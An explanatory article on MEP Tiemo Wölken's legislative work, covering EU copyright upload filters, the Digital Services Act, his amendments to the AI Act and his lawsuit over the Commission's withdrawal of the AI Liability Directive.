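# Tiemo Wölken on AI liability, the EU AI Act and copyright

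## Who is Tiemo Wölken, and how did he come to work on digital law?

Tiemo Wölken, a German politician and trained lawyer born in 1985, became a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) in November 2016. He belongs to Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD) and sits with the centre-left Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D) in Parliament. His work on artificial intelligence includes amendments to the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It also includes a court action against the European Commission for withdrawing a directive on liability for harm involving AI. He has also taken positions on the use of copyrighted works to train AI. He came to these subjects through copyright and the regulation of online platforms.

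### Career and offices

Wölken studied law at the University of Osnabrück, where he specialised in European public law, and took a master's degree in international law at the University of Hull in 2013. He has been a lawyer since 2016, according to the European Centre for Press and Media Freedom's profile *Tiemo Wölken* (2022). He entered the European Parliament on 14 November that year, replacing Matthias Groote, who had resigned to run for local office. He was re-elected in 2019 and again in 2024, when he stood twelfth on the SPD's national list, according to the federal returning officer's *Alphabetical list of all elected candidates*. The party won fourteen seats that year, which put him two places above the cutoff.

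In his first term he sat on the environment committee and then on the budget committee, neither of which handles much digital law. But the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) put him in charge of a copyright proposal on broadcasters' online services. The Commission wanted to let broadcasters clear the rights for these services in their home country only. Wölken tried to widen that rule, but in November 2017 the committee limited it to news and current affairs. The final negotiated law, Directive (EU) 2019/789, falls between his version and the committee's.

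After the 2019 election he moved to JURI, where the S&D immediately made him its coordinator. Petitjean's *Overview of political group coordinators by committee* lists him in that post in July 2019, alongside Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who kept the same post for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). A conference biography, Progressive Governance's *Tiemo Wölken* (2021), describes him as still the S&D's spokesman on legal policy in June 2021. By July 2022 he was coordinator for the environment committee instead and an ordinary member of JURI, according to ECPMF.

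The S&D chose him again as environment coordinator in July 2024, as Table.Media's *S&D and Greens appoint further coordinators* (2024) reported. In spring 2025 the group's own page, Socialists and Democrats' *Tiemo WÖLKEN*, listed him in that post, as a full member of the public health committee and as a substitute in JURI, where he had still been a full member in April 2024. He is no longer JURI coordinator. Parliament redistributes committee posts halfway through each term, next in January 2027, so his current posts would ordinarily last through 2026. A substitute can table amendments and take on reports, but votes in committee only when a full member of the group is absent.

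He has also worked on digital policy in Germany, representing the SPD in the working group on the subject when the party negotiated a coalition with Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats in March 2025.

### How an MEP shapes a law

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on one text. In Parliament, one lead committee handles each proposal and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's text and leads the negotiations on it. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the proposal and negotiate for their groups. Committee members propose amendments, and the rapporteur and shadows try to combine these into compromises before the committee votes. Other committees may suggest amendments in an opinion, which the lead committee can ignore. The whole Parliament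 can amend the result in plenary. A small team then negotiates with the Council and the Commission in meetings called trilogues, and the plenary votes on the outcome.

Coordinators work above the level of individual files. Petitjean explained that they prepare a committee's decisions on procedure and on who becomes rapporteur, can appoint shadow rapporteurs, and rally their group's members for important votes. Much of this work is not recorded in the documents, so a coordinator's influence is harder to measure than a rapporteur's.

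Wölken has done all of these jobs. Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's records, lists seven committee opinions by him in *7 Opinions of Tiemo WÖLKEN*, including one on the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms) and one on the Chips Act. Its *7 Shadow reports of Tiemo WÖLKEN* includes Parliament's report on intellectual property rights for the development of AI. He was also JURI's rapporteur on the directive against abusive lawsuits meant to silence journalists and campaigners, which became law in 2024. In health and environment policy, where he now holds his main office, his largest file was the regulation in the EU's new pharmaceutical package, which Parliament adopted after three years of work, according to the Socialists and Democrats' *S&Ds celebrate pharma package adoption*.

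### Upload filters and Article 17

The dispute over upload filters came before most of this, during his first term. An upload filter is software that checks users' uploads against protected works and blocks matches. In September 2016 the Commission proposed a directive on copyright in the digital single market. Its Article 13 (Article 17 in the final text) dealt with services such as YouTube, whose users upload music, film clips and pictures that often belong to someone else. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a hosting service was not liable for a user's infringement if it didn't know about it and removed the file once it did. Some courts had begun to doubt whether a business as active as YouTube qualified for this protection, but in practice rightsholders sent a notice for each file and had little bargaining power.

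Article 17 changes their position in four steps:

1. A service that stores large amounts of protected material uploaded by its users, and organises and promotes it for profit, performs a copyright-relevant act of its own when it gives the public access. It therefore needs permission from the rightsholders, normally a licence.
2. Without permission the service is itself liable for the infringement, and the old protection for hosts no longer covers it.
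3. It escapes liability only if it can show three things. It made "best efforts" to get permission. It made best efforts, by the professional standards of the industry, to keep out the specific works about which rightsholders had given it the necessary information. And whenever it received a well-founded notice, it removed the file quickly and made best efforts to stop it from coming back.
4. Services that are less than three years old and turn over less than €10 million a year have lighter duties. They must seek licences and act on notices, and have to prevent repeat uploads only once they pass five million visitors a month.

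The article does not require platforms to install a filter. It rules out any general obligation to monitor and requires that lawful uploads stay available. Critics answered that a large platform had no other way to meet the third step. To keep a particular song off a site, the operator has to compare every incoming file with a reference copy, and when users upload hundreds of hours of video a minute, only software can do that. The software can find a match, but it cannot reliably determine whether ten seconds of film are piracy, a parody or part of a review, because that depends on context. Platforms also have an incentive to block too much, since they risk damages for a file they wrongly let through and very little for one they wrongly block.

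Filters also raised a worry about competition. In *Frisch gefiltert* (Park, 2019), published in the German weekly Jungle World just after the vote, Enno Park argued that filters could end up helping the internet giants who were supposed to pay. Google already had a matching system, Content ID, which had cost it a great deal of money. A smaller rival would have to build or rent one.

Wölken and his party, the SPD, opposed upload filters but did not want the directive to fail. On 5 July 2018 Parliament refused, by 318 votes to 278, to open negotiations on the text that JURI had approved under Voss, the rapporteur. The SPD's group in the Bundestag, the German parliament, welcomed the result the same day and noted that the party's MEPs had voted for it (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Upload-Filter gefährden die Meinungsfreiheit*, 2018). The party's digital-policy spokespeople backed its MEPs in seeking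 a directive without Article 13 and urged the other groups to strike the article and pass the rest (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion). In September 2018 the plenary approved an amended text for negotiation that still included Article 13. The Bundestag group responded that it would be irresponsible to let the reform fail, because it contained so much that protected authors, but that the negotiators now had to find a way to do without filters (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Für ein starkes Urheberrecht ohne Uploadfilter*).

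They did not find one. Germany and France settled their differences over the exemption for small firms in February 2019, and the article stayed in the text. The SPD's coalition agreement with the Christian Democrats had rejected compulsory filters as disproportionate, and the SPD's Berlin branch accused the chancellor, Angela Merkel, of breaking the agreement in a back-room deal with Paris. The branch's resolution, *Das Internet darf nicht gefiltert werden* (2019), put most of the blame on the Christian Democrats, although the SPD was in the same government.

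Voss and the other supporters began by arguing that platforms earned advertising revenue from music and film that drew people to their sites, while the people who had made the works received little of it. The music industry called the difference the "value gap". Supporters argued that a musician could not negotiate seriously with a company that was entitled to carry the work until somebody complained. Liability would give the company a reason to buy a licence, and once it had one, there would be nothing to block. They also pointed out that the largest platforms had been matching uploads for years, on their own terms and without any legal duty towards users, whereas the directive would protect quotation and parody and give users a right to complain to a human being. This argument is stronger than the slogans of the time suggested. Its weakness is that no platform can license everything from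 everybody, and the duty to keep works out applies in full to whatever remains unlicensed.

Parliament voted on 26 March 2019, a few days after large demonstrations in German cities. The opponents' best chance was a procedural motion to allow votes on individual amendments, which would have let members delete the article and keep the rest of the directive. The motion failed by 317 votes to 312. Enough members to reverse that result said afterwards that they had pressed the wrong button, but Parliament only records such corrections in the minutes and does not change the result. The directive then passed by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions.

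The German government voted for the copyright directive in the Council in April, declaring that the aim must be to make upload filters largely unnecessary. A month later, Florian Post, an SPD member of the Bundestag, listed ways to achieve this. They included collective licences through collecting societies, a duty to license on reasonable terms, and copyright exceptions that let anyone use a work but entitle its author to payment (Post, 2019). All of these would pay creators without requiring anyone to block uploads, which is close to what the SPD had wanted from the beginning.

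### The Court's answer

Poland had meanwhile asked the Court of Justice of the EU to annul the parts of Article 17 that oblige platforms to keep works off their services, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided on 26 April 2022, the Court largely agreed with the critics on the facts. It found that a platform that must prevent uploads has to review them beforehand and, depending on the number and type of files, may have no alternative to automatic recognition and filtering. This restricts users' freedom of expression and information.

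The Court nevertheless upheld the article because it found that protecting intellectual property justified the restriction and that there were enough safeguards. Platforms have to act only on information or notices from rightsholders, and they cannot be required to block content if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know that it is unlawful. Users must be able to complain and have a human review the decision. Most importantly, the Court held that platforms must ensure lawful uploads stay available, while they need only make their best efforts to block unlawful ones. A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would therefore breach the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

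How much that helps depends on whether such a filter exists. On the day of the judgment, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained that upload filters would in effect remain, which it called diametrically opposed to the basic idea of a free internet (Bitkom, 2022). Bitkom represents companies that have to run the filters, but the judgment supports its claim that they remain. The Court ruled out indiscriminate filtering and left national legislatures to draw the line. Germany had already tried to do so in its 2021 implementing law. Under that law, an upload is presumed lawful if it uses less than half of a work, combines it with other material and is either very short (up to 15 seconds of film or music, for instance) or marked by the user as permitted. It then generally stays online until the platform has decided on any complaint.

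### The 2020 report on the Digital Services Act

Soon after joining JURI, Wölken got the chance to write rules himself. The Commission had announced a Digital Services Act, a general law on the duties of online platforms, and three committees set out what they wanted in it before there was a proposal. Wölken was rapporteur for JURI's report on civil and commercial law (2020/2019(INL)), which Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020. In this type of own-initiative report, Parliament formally asks the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. The report's annex contained a draft regulation on users' contractual rights when platforms manage their content.

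Much of it seems to respond to Article 17. Parliament opposed upload filters and other checks before publication, and it wanted independent courts, not companies, to make the final decision on whether content was legal. It wanted platforms to set up a clear procedure for notices, tell users why they had removed something and submit to independent dispute settlement bodies. Disputed content was to stay visible while it was being assessed.

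The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, contains most of the procedure. Users can report illegal content, and they receive reasons when a platform removes or demotes their posts. They can then complain to the platform and, after that, turn to a certified out-of-court body. Platforms may not decide complaints by software alone. The act also keeps the ban on general monitoring obligations. However, it does not require disputed content to stay up or forbid platforms from filtering voluntarily, so users whose posts are removed have to challenge the removal to get them restored.

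The report went further on algorithms than legislators were willing to go. It proposed letting users switch off any ranking of content other than chronological order, or have software of their choice sort it. The act requires all platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, and very large ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer an option that does not rely on profiling. That option need not be chronological; a list of the most popular content in the country would qualify. The act does not give outside software a right of access to sort content.

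Parliament had also invited the Commission to consider phasing out targeted advertising and eventually banning it. The act bans it only where platforms profile minors or use sensitive data, such as religion or health. The report proposed a European agency to audit algorithms and impose fines. Under the act, very large platforms instead pay independent auditors every year, and the Commission supervises the platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

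Not all of the overlap can be credited to Wölken. The Commission presented its proposal on 15 December 2020, eight weeks after the vote, so its drafts must have been far advanced by the time of the vote. The reports of the other two committees also made several of the same demands. The demands most distinctive of his report, such as the chronological feed and the rule that disputed content stays up, mostly became law in a weaker form or not at all. The act also did not undo the defeat of 2019, because it applies without prejudice to EU copyright law and so left Article 17 in force.

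## What did he want the AI Act to do?

Wölken wanted the AI Act to hold every AI system to binding principles and to give people a way to challenge decisions that these systems influenced. He also wanted a European agency to help enforce the law. He pursued these aims almost entirely through amendments he signed with other Social Democrats. Several of the amendments originated in a resolution that Parliament adopted before the Commission proposed the Act.

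### The 2020 resolution on AI ethics

On 20 October 2020, Parliament adopted both Wölken's report on the Digital Services Act and a resolution on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies. The resolution's rapporteur was Ibán García Del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law and supplied a draft. The draft would have required anyone who developed, deployed or used high-risk AI to respect principles such as human oversight, safety and non-discrimination, and would have allowed people to seek redress if an AI system infringed their rights.

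When JURI voted on the text, Wölken commented on it as the S&D's coordinator for legal affairs in the group's press release *S&Ds*. He described the task as balancing the protection of citizens with support for innovation. He called the proposal "a cautious but determined first step" and singled out governance, the right to redress and the protection of whistle-blowers. He defended legal obligations for technologies with a high potential for ethical risk. García Del Blanco, rather than Wölken, called for a European Agency for AI in that press release. By March 2022 Wölken had backed both an agency and principles for all kinds of AI.

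### His part in the file

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few practices, set strict duties for high-risk systems and required certain other systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they were AI. It left almost everything else to voluntary codes of conduct. Two committees, Internal Market and Civil Liberties, led Parliament's work. Their rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The European Parliament (2022) published their draft report that April. The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) gave an opinion and had more say over some articles than an advisory committee normally does. Axel Voss wrote the opinion, and Wölken, a member of JURI, tabled amendments to it.

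Parltrack's *165 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* contains one amendment from June 2022, and the rest are JURI amendments dated 24 March 2022. His personal part was smaller than the total suggests. Many of the 165 only repeat a change of wording throughout the text, such as replacing "Board" with "Agency". In the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), García Del Blanco's name comes first on nearly all of them, followed by Wölken, his SPD colleague René Repasi and usually Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese Socialist. The order is not alphabetical, so García Del Blanco probably took the lead, as he had in 2020. The only main proposal Wölken tabled alone was on the right to an explanation.

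### Principles for every AI system

Amendment 502 would have added an article on "trustworthy AI", with nine principles for all AI systems in the EU, whatever their risk. Some of the principles, such as privacy, reliability and traceability, were familiar from data protection or product safety law. Others went well beyond those laws and would have required developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) to minimise their systems' environmental footprint and negative effects on social and gender inequalities and on democracy.

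The four signatories wanted these principles to be binding. Every developer and deployer would have had to draw up a code of conduct explaining how it applied them, and then complete a "trustworthy AI technology assessment". A related amendment would have let national authorities cite a breach of the principles when restricting a system. The Commission's draft already set fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of most obligations, and these fines would apparently have applied to breaches of the principles too.

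The obvious objection is that the principles create legal uncertainty. A company that makes a spam filter can find out how to keep logs, but it cannot easily know when it has done enough to minimise its product's "negative societal impact", and it may be fined for getting this wrong. The amendment partly addressed this by having the European standards bodies turn the principles into measurable objectives, so that companies could follow a technical standard instead of interpreting ethics themselves. That only works if the standards arrive in time. The standards for high-risk systems were late, even though they rest on much more specific rules, and in 2025 the Commission proposed to delay those rules as a result, which makes the objection look stronger now than it did in 2022.

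JURI kept the idea but softened it. It approved Voss's opinion by 17 votes to one on 5 September 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) refers to "general principles" in line with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, where the Social Democrats had written "ethical principles". The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), its negotiating position of 14 June 2023, had an article on principles for all AI systems, but only required operators to make their best efforts to follow them. The adopted Act has no such article, though a recital mentions seven non-binding principles from an expert group. Codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk remain voluntary.

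### Literacy, self-assessment and general-purpose systems

Amendment 505, a more modest proposal, was much more successful. It would have required developers and deployers to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy of their staff", meaning the knowledge people need to use AI systems properly and recognise their risks. They would have had to take account of their staff's training and of the people on whom the system would be used. Article 4 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, repeats the quoted phrase and most of the rest of the amendment's sentence. It adds that companies must do this "to their best extent", and it leaves out the amendment's description of what staff should learn.

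This is the closest match between the amendments and the Act, and JURI's opinion contains a recital on literacy with much of the same language, so the Act's text may well have come from the amendment. But that does not prove Wölken's own influence, because four members signed the amendment, García Del Blanco had called for digital literacy in 2020, and Benifei, who negotiated the Act, came from the same political group. The same caution applies to every match below. Other groups also made similar proposals. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, tabled his own proposals for principles covering all AI systems and for a right to an explanation.

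Amendment 576 would have required deployers to assess their systems themselves. They would first have had to determine whether a system was banned or high-risk, then describe its purpose, the people it could affect, the possible harm and the measures against it. They would also have had to answer practical questions, such as whether those people could opt out and whether anyone could reverse the result. Deployers would have had to keep a record of the assessment for as long as the system was in use.

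The Act splits this task between providers and deployers. The provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed, is mainly responsible for working out whether the system is high-risk. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that sorts job applications with AI does not have to make this assessment. Article 27 is stricter than the amendment in one respect, because deployers must notify the authority of the results and not just keep them on file.

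The Social Democrats also addressed general-purpose AI, eight months before the release of ChatGPT made it a political issue. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's general model cannot meet the rules for high-risk systems if it knows nothing about the model. Amendment 760 therefore required developers of general-purpose systems to pass on the information such firms needed and to register the systems in an EU database. Liberal and conservative members of JURI wanted lighter rules. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, proposed that placing a general-purpose system on the market should not by itself bring it under the Act.

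The Act goes further than either side proposed. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models have copyright duties and must give documentation to the companies that build on their models. Providers of the most powerful models have additional safety obligations. The amendment would have required providers to register general-purpose systems in the public database, but the Act does not require this for general-purpose models.

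### A European agency for data and AI

More than thirty of the amendments, most of them numbered between 779 and 820, would have replaced the Commission's planned European Artificial Intelligence Board with a European Agency for Data and Artificial Intelligence. The Commission would have chaired and staffed the Board, whereas the agency would have had an elected chair and its own secretariat. National authorities, the Commission and three other EU bodies would have sat on the agency's board, and a standing group of companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and academics would have advised the agency.

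Much of the agency's work would have been guidance, including help for small firms. It would also have run the database of high-risk systems and supervised the EU institutions' own use of AI, with the power to fine them. People could have turned to it if their national authority failed to act or if a system had harmed them across borders. When one country restricted an AI system and another objected, the agency would have decided who was right, a decision the Commission's draft reserved for the Commission.

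In his draft report for Parliament's special committee on AI, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021), Voss preferred a board to a new agency, which he called costly. His opinion for JURI also aimed to avoid duplication and parallel management, Agence Europe reported. García Del Blanco had argued in 2020 that an agency would be the most efficient way to coordinate the national authorities. Without one, up to 27 countries could interpret the same rule differently, and companies would bear some of the resulting cost.

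JURI sided with Voss for the time being. Its opinion kept the Board but asked the Commission to consider, within three years of the Act's application, whether the EU needed an agency. Parliament's position of June 2023 came close to the Social Democrats' idea, proposing an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. In the adopted Act, the AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Social Democrats did not get the independence they wanted for it. The Board consists of national representatives, and a separate forum advises the Board and the Commission. The EU still had the expense of a central body, because the Commission had to recruit specialists for the AI Office. The Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the office needs more powers.

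### The right to ask why

The Commission's draft regulated companies and authorities but gave no rights to the people affected by AI systems, such as a woman whom a bank turns down for a loan after an AI system scores her application. Amendments 882 to 887 would have given these people rights of their own.

1. She asks the bank for its reasons. It must explain the logic of the decision, the main factors and their relative weight. It must also tell her which data about her it used, including inferences. If the system concluded from several changes of address that her income was unstable, she would learn that.
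2. She suspects that the bank has broken the Act, because the system seems to penalise people who move often. On 1 March she complains to the supervisory authority, which must hear her.
3. By 1 June the authority must send her a preliminary reply with the measures it intends to take. By 1 September it must decide.
4. If it misses either deadline, or if she disagrees with its decision, she can go to court. She can ask a non-profit organisation to do all this for her, and the organisation could also complain without her.

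The Act gives her less than the amendments would have. Credit scoring is high-risk, so Article 86 entitles her to an explanation, but only of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not mention the data or the weights. Article 85 lets her complain without showing that the system harmed her, which the amendment would have required. The authority must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work, but it has no deadline, and if it does nothing she must rely on national law to take it to court. Under Article 110, consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, as amendment 887 proposed. Article 87 extends EU whistle-blower protection to people who report breaches, which the amendments also proposed. Compensation was a matter for separate legislation.

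The Act also covers fewer decisions than Wölken proposed. His right to an explanation would have applied to any AI system whose output led to a decision with legal or other significant effects. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems on the Act's list, which excludes software that detects financial fraud. If a bank blocks a customer's account because such software flagged it, the customer has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

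Wölken went further than his colleagues García Del Blanco and Repasi on the right to an explanation. They tabled an almost identical right, but exempted systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. Wölken left that exemption out, and his version allowed exceptions only if a law provided for them and protected the person in some other way. This could matter a great deal to someone whom the police stop because of a computer's risk score. Article 86 also has no general exemption for the police, and allows exceptions that follow from EU or national law. It is closer to Wölken's text than to his colleagues', though it does not expressly require other safeguards.

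Much of this arguably duplicates existing law. The General Data Protection Regulation already lets people complain to an authority and ask about the logic of automated decisions, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). New consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, give rejected borrowers a right to an explanation and to human review. The counterargument is that data protection law covers only personal data, and that its rules on automated decisions fit badly when an employee makes the final decision on a computer's advice. The legislators compromised by making Article 86 apply only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

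### Online advertising

The one amendment outside JURI, number 3241, went to the lead committees on 13 June 2022. It would have classified all AI systems for delivering online advertising to internet users as high-risk, which would have required risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Wölken's 2020 report had already asked the Commission to consider phasing out targeted advertising, but this amendment was much broader. It covered advertisements based on a person's browsing history as well as those matched to the content of a page, such as one for running shoes beside an article on marathons.

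The Act did not adopt Wölken's proposed rule. Advertising appears on the high-risk list mainly where employers use AI to target job advertisements. After the law was in force, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission to treat behavioural advertising as a prohibited practice in its *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2024). That would be stricter than Wölken's rule but would cover a narrower target.

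### The 2026 omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act in an "omnibus", a package meant to simplify digital law. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Commission wanted them to start only once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final date on which they would apply even if they were not. Parliament's committees set fixed dates instead because companies needed "legal certainty and predictability", as PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* reported. They approved their text by 101 votes to nine, with eight abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. On 26 March 2026 the plenary adopted Parliament's position for negotiations with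 the Council by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

The proposal affected several provisions that resemble Wölken's amendments. The Commission wanted to end companies' general duty to ensure AI literacy and instead have the Commission and the member states promote it. Deployers of high-risk systems would still have had to train their staff. The European Parliament (2026) amended that part of the proposal. The Commission also wanted to give the AI Office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large platforms. This would bring enforcement closer to the central body the Social Democrats had wanted, although it would remain inside the Commission.

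The Commission did not change the wording of the rights to complain and to receive an explanation, but the delay could still weaken them. Parliament's date for systems such as credit scoring was 2 December 2027, and the bank would not have to assess the effect on fundamental rights until then. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter but applies only to high-risk systems, so the woman who was refused a loan might have trouble using it before that date.

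Parliament's press release gives only the totals of the plenary vote, not how Wölken voted, and no public statement by him on the omnibus has been found.

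## Why did he sue the Commission over the AI Liability Directive?

Wölken sued the Commission in July 2025 because it had not given him the documents he requested on its withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The AI Act lets people complain about an AI system and sometimes ask for an explanation, but it does not compensate them for harm. Wölken said the Commission could have used his requests to clear up rumours of American pressure. He is suing only for the documents, so winning would not bring the directive back.

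### What Parliament asked for in 2020

Parliament called for liability rules on 20 October 2020, the day it adopted its resolution on AI ethics. Axel Voss was the rapporteur for the liability resolution, which passed by 626 votes to 25. It contained a draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, meaning they would have had to pay for harm their systems caused even if they had done nothing wrong. Operators of all other systems would have been liable only if they were at fault, but they would have had to prove that they were not, for instance by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates.

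Evelyne Gebhardt, a German Social Democrat, negotiated the text as the S&D's shadow rapporteur. In the S&D Group's press release *Artificial Intelligence needs to protect consumers and human creators*, she argued that ordinary users cannot trace how a flaw in an AI system led to their loss and should not have to. She also said the group had fought to include non-material damage, such as discrimination based on sex or ethnicity. However, the draft covered non-material harm only if it was significant and resulted in a verifiable economic loss. Wölken commented only on intellectual property in the press release.

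Under strict liability, victims don't have to argue about what happened inside the software. But it can be harsh on an operator who bought a system in good faith and understands it no better than the victim does. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone objected that strict liability for every user of a high-risk system, including non-experts, could be disproportionate.

### What the Commission proposed in 2022

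The Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 was much more cautious. National law would still determine what counted as fault, which kinds of damage victims could claim for and how much they would get. The proposal would only help victims prove their case, in two ways.

A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. The victim first had to request the evidence herself and be refused. She then had to give the court enough facts to make a claim for damages plausible. She could seek the order before suing anyone, to find out whether a lawsuit was worthwhile. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and it had to protect trade secrets. If a defendant in a damages case ignored the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the duty in question, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

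The proposal also contained a rebuttable presumption of causation. It generally applied if three conditions were met:

1. The defendant was at fault because it had breached a legal duty intended to prevent this kind of damage.
2. It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce.
3. The system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage.

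The court would then presume that the fault had caused the output, which an outsider can hardly prove because the link lies inside the software. The victim would still have to prove the rest of the claim, and the defendant could rebut the presumption.

For high-risk systems, only breaches of certain AI Act duties counted as fault, and the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably access enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. Frattone thought terms like "plausibility" and "excessive difficulty" were too vague to produce the same results in 27 countries.

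### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an experienced engineer applies for a job. The employer uses recruitment software bought from a developer. The software gives her a low score, and a rejection goes out automatically. She later hears that several women with similar qualifications were also rejected, while men with less experience were invited to interviews.

Under the Commission's proposal, her case against the developer might have gone like this:

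1. She asks the developer how it trained and tested the software, and it refuses to tell her. Recruitment software is high-risk, so she can ask a court to order disclosure. What she has heard about the other applicants may be enough to make her claim plausible.
2. The documents show that the developer trained the software mostly on the careers of men and never checked it for bias. This breaches the AI Act's rules on training data.
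3. The court finds it reasonably likely that this breach affected her score and presumes that it did.
4. She proves that the low score led to her rejection, and what the rejection cost her.
5. The developer can still win by showing that she would have had the same score without the biased data.

Her case would have been much weaker if a recruiter had looked at the score before rejecting her. A recital excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage could be traced to a person in the usual way. But recruiters with hundreds of applications may just follow the ranking. Frattone considered the exclusion a serious weakness, though she thought courts could have got around it. In its *Schufa* judgment (C-634/21), the Court of Justice had treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right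 if the lender relied heavily on it.

The new Product Liability Directive is of almost no use to the engineer. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 and makes producers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. However, it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Neither lost wages nor discrimination is enough on its own. If the rejection made her ill, she would still have to convince a court that biased software is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If a robot had injured her at the interview, she could claim for the injury and the wages she lost because of it, and could use the directive's own rules on disclosure and presumptions.

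That leaves national law, which helps her more than one might expect from the debate in Brussels, at least against the employer. EU equality directives have long required national courts to make the employer prove there was no discrimination once an applicant establishes facts that suggest it. This applies whether a person or a computer rejected her. In *Meister* (C-415/10), which also concerned a rejected applicant for a technical job, the Court of Justice held in 2012 that that applicant had no right to know whom the employer had hired, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to tell her anything. German law gives applicants two months to claim, and limits compensation to three months' salary if they would not have got the job even without discrimination.

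She has much less legal protection against the developer. Equality law is mainly directed at employers, so she would generally have to sue under ordinary tort law and prove fault and causation without the proposal's help. The developer may also plead trade secrets. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted in the IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI liability directive from consideration*, said that victims of AI discrimination still have recourse under national law and that outcomes do not usually differ massively between countries. That seems fair for a claim against an employer, but it is optimistic for one against a software company in another member state.

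### How the Commission withdrew it

Parliament set the proposal aside until it had finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent an updated version that matched the Act's wording. It also increased the responsibility of companies that deploy AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In September 2024 a study by Parliament's research service proposed going further, with rules for all software and a mix of strict and fault-based liability. Voss, again the rapporteur, planned to publish his draft in June 2025 and hold the plenary vote in February 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

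On 11 February 2025, the Commission adopted its work programme for the year, which listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission left open whether it would propose something else. Kroet (2025) reported in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that the Commission had also indicated the directive could remain under consideration if Parliament and the Council committed to extensive work on it over the coming year.

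A week later, the political coordinators in the Internal Market committee wanted to continue with the directive. But on 20 May the same committee voted by 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting it, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee asked JURI, the committee in charge, to propose that Parliament also reject the directive. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the withdrawal at the end of July, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. The withdrawal became formal when it was published on 6 October, according to Preiss (2025) in *Withdrawal of patent, AI liability bill cemented by EU Commission*.

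### Was the Commission right?

After more than two years, neither Parliament nor the Council had a position on the directive, and the Council had held only preliminary discussions. This partly supports the Commission's prediction that negotiations would fail. But they had hardly begun, Parliament had deliberately waited for the AI Act, and Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, wanted to continue. The prediction looked more plausible after the vote in May than it had in February.

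Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways", Kroet reported. That is a weakness, because the directive leaves fault and duties of care to national law. But without it, member states still have 27 sets of rules, with no common minimum for AI. Her objection is a better argument for a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state, than for no law at all. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, had already suggested a regulation.

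The conservative Andreas Schwab, from the same German party as Voss, wanted to see how the AI Act worked and reconsider liability after two years. Technology companies said that the Product Liability Directive already covered the issue. Their argument is good for physical injuries, but the directive leaves out much other harm, such as the engineer's lost job.

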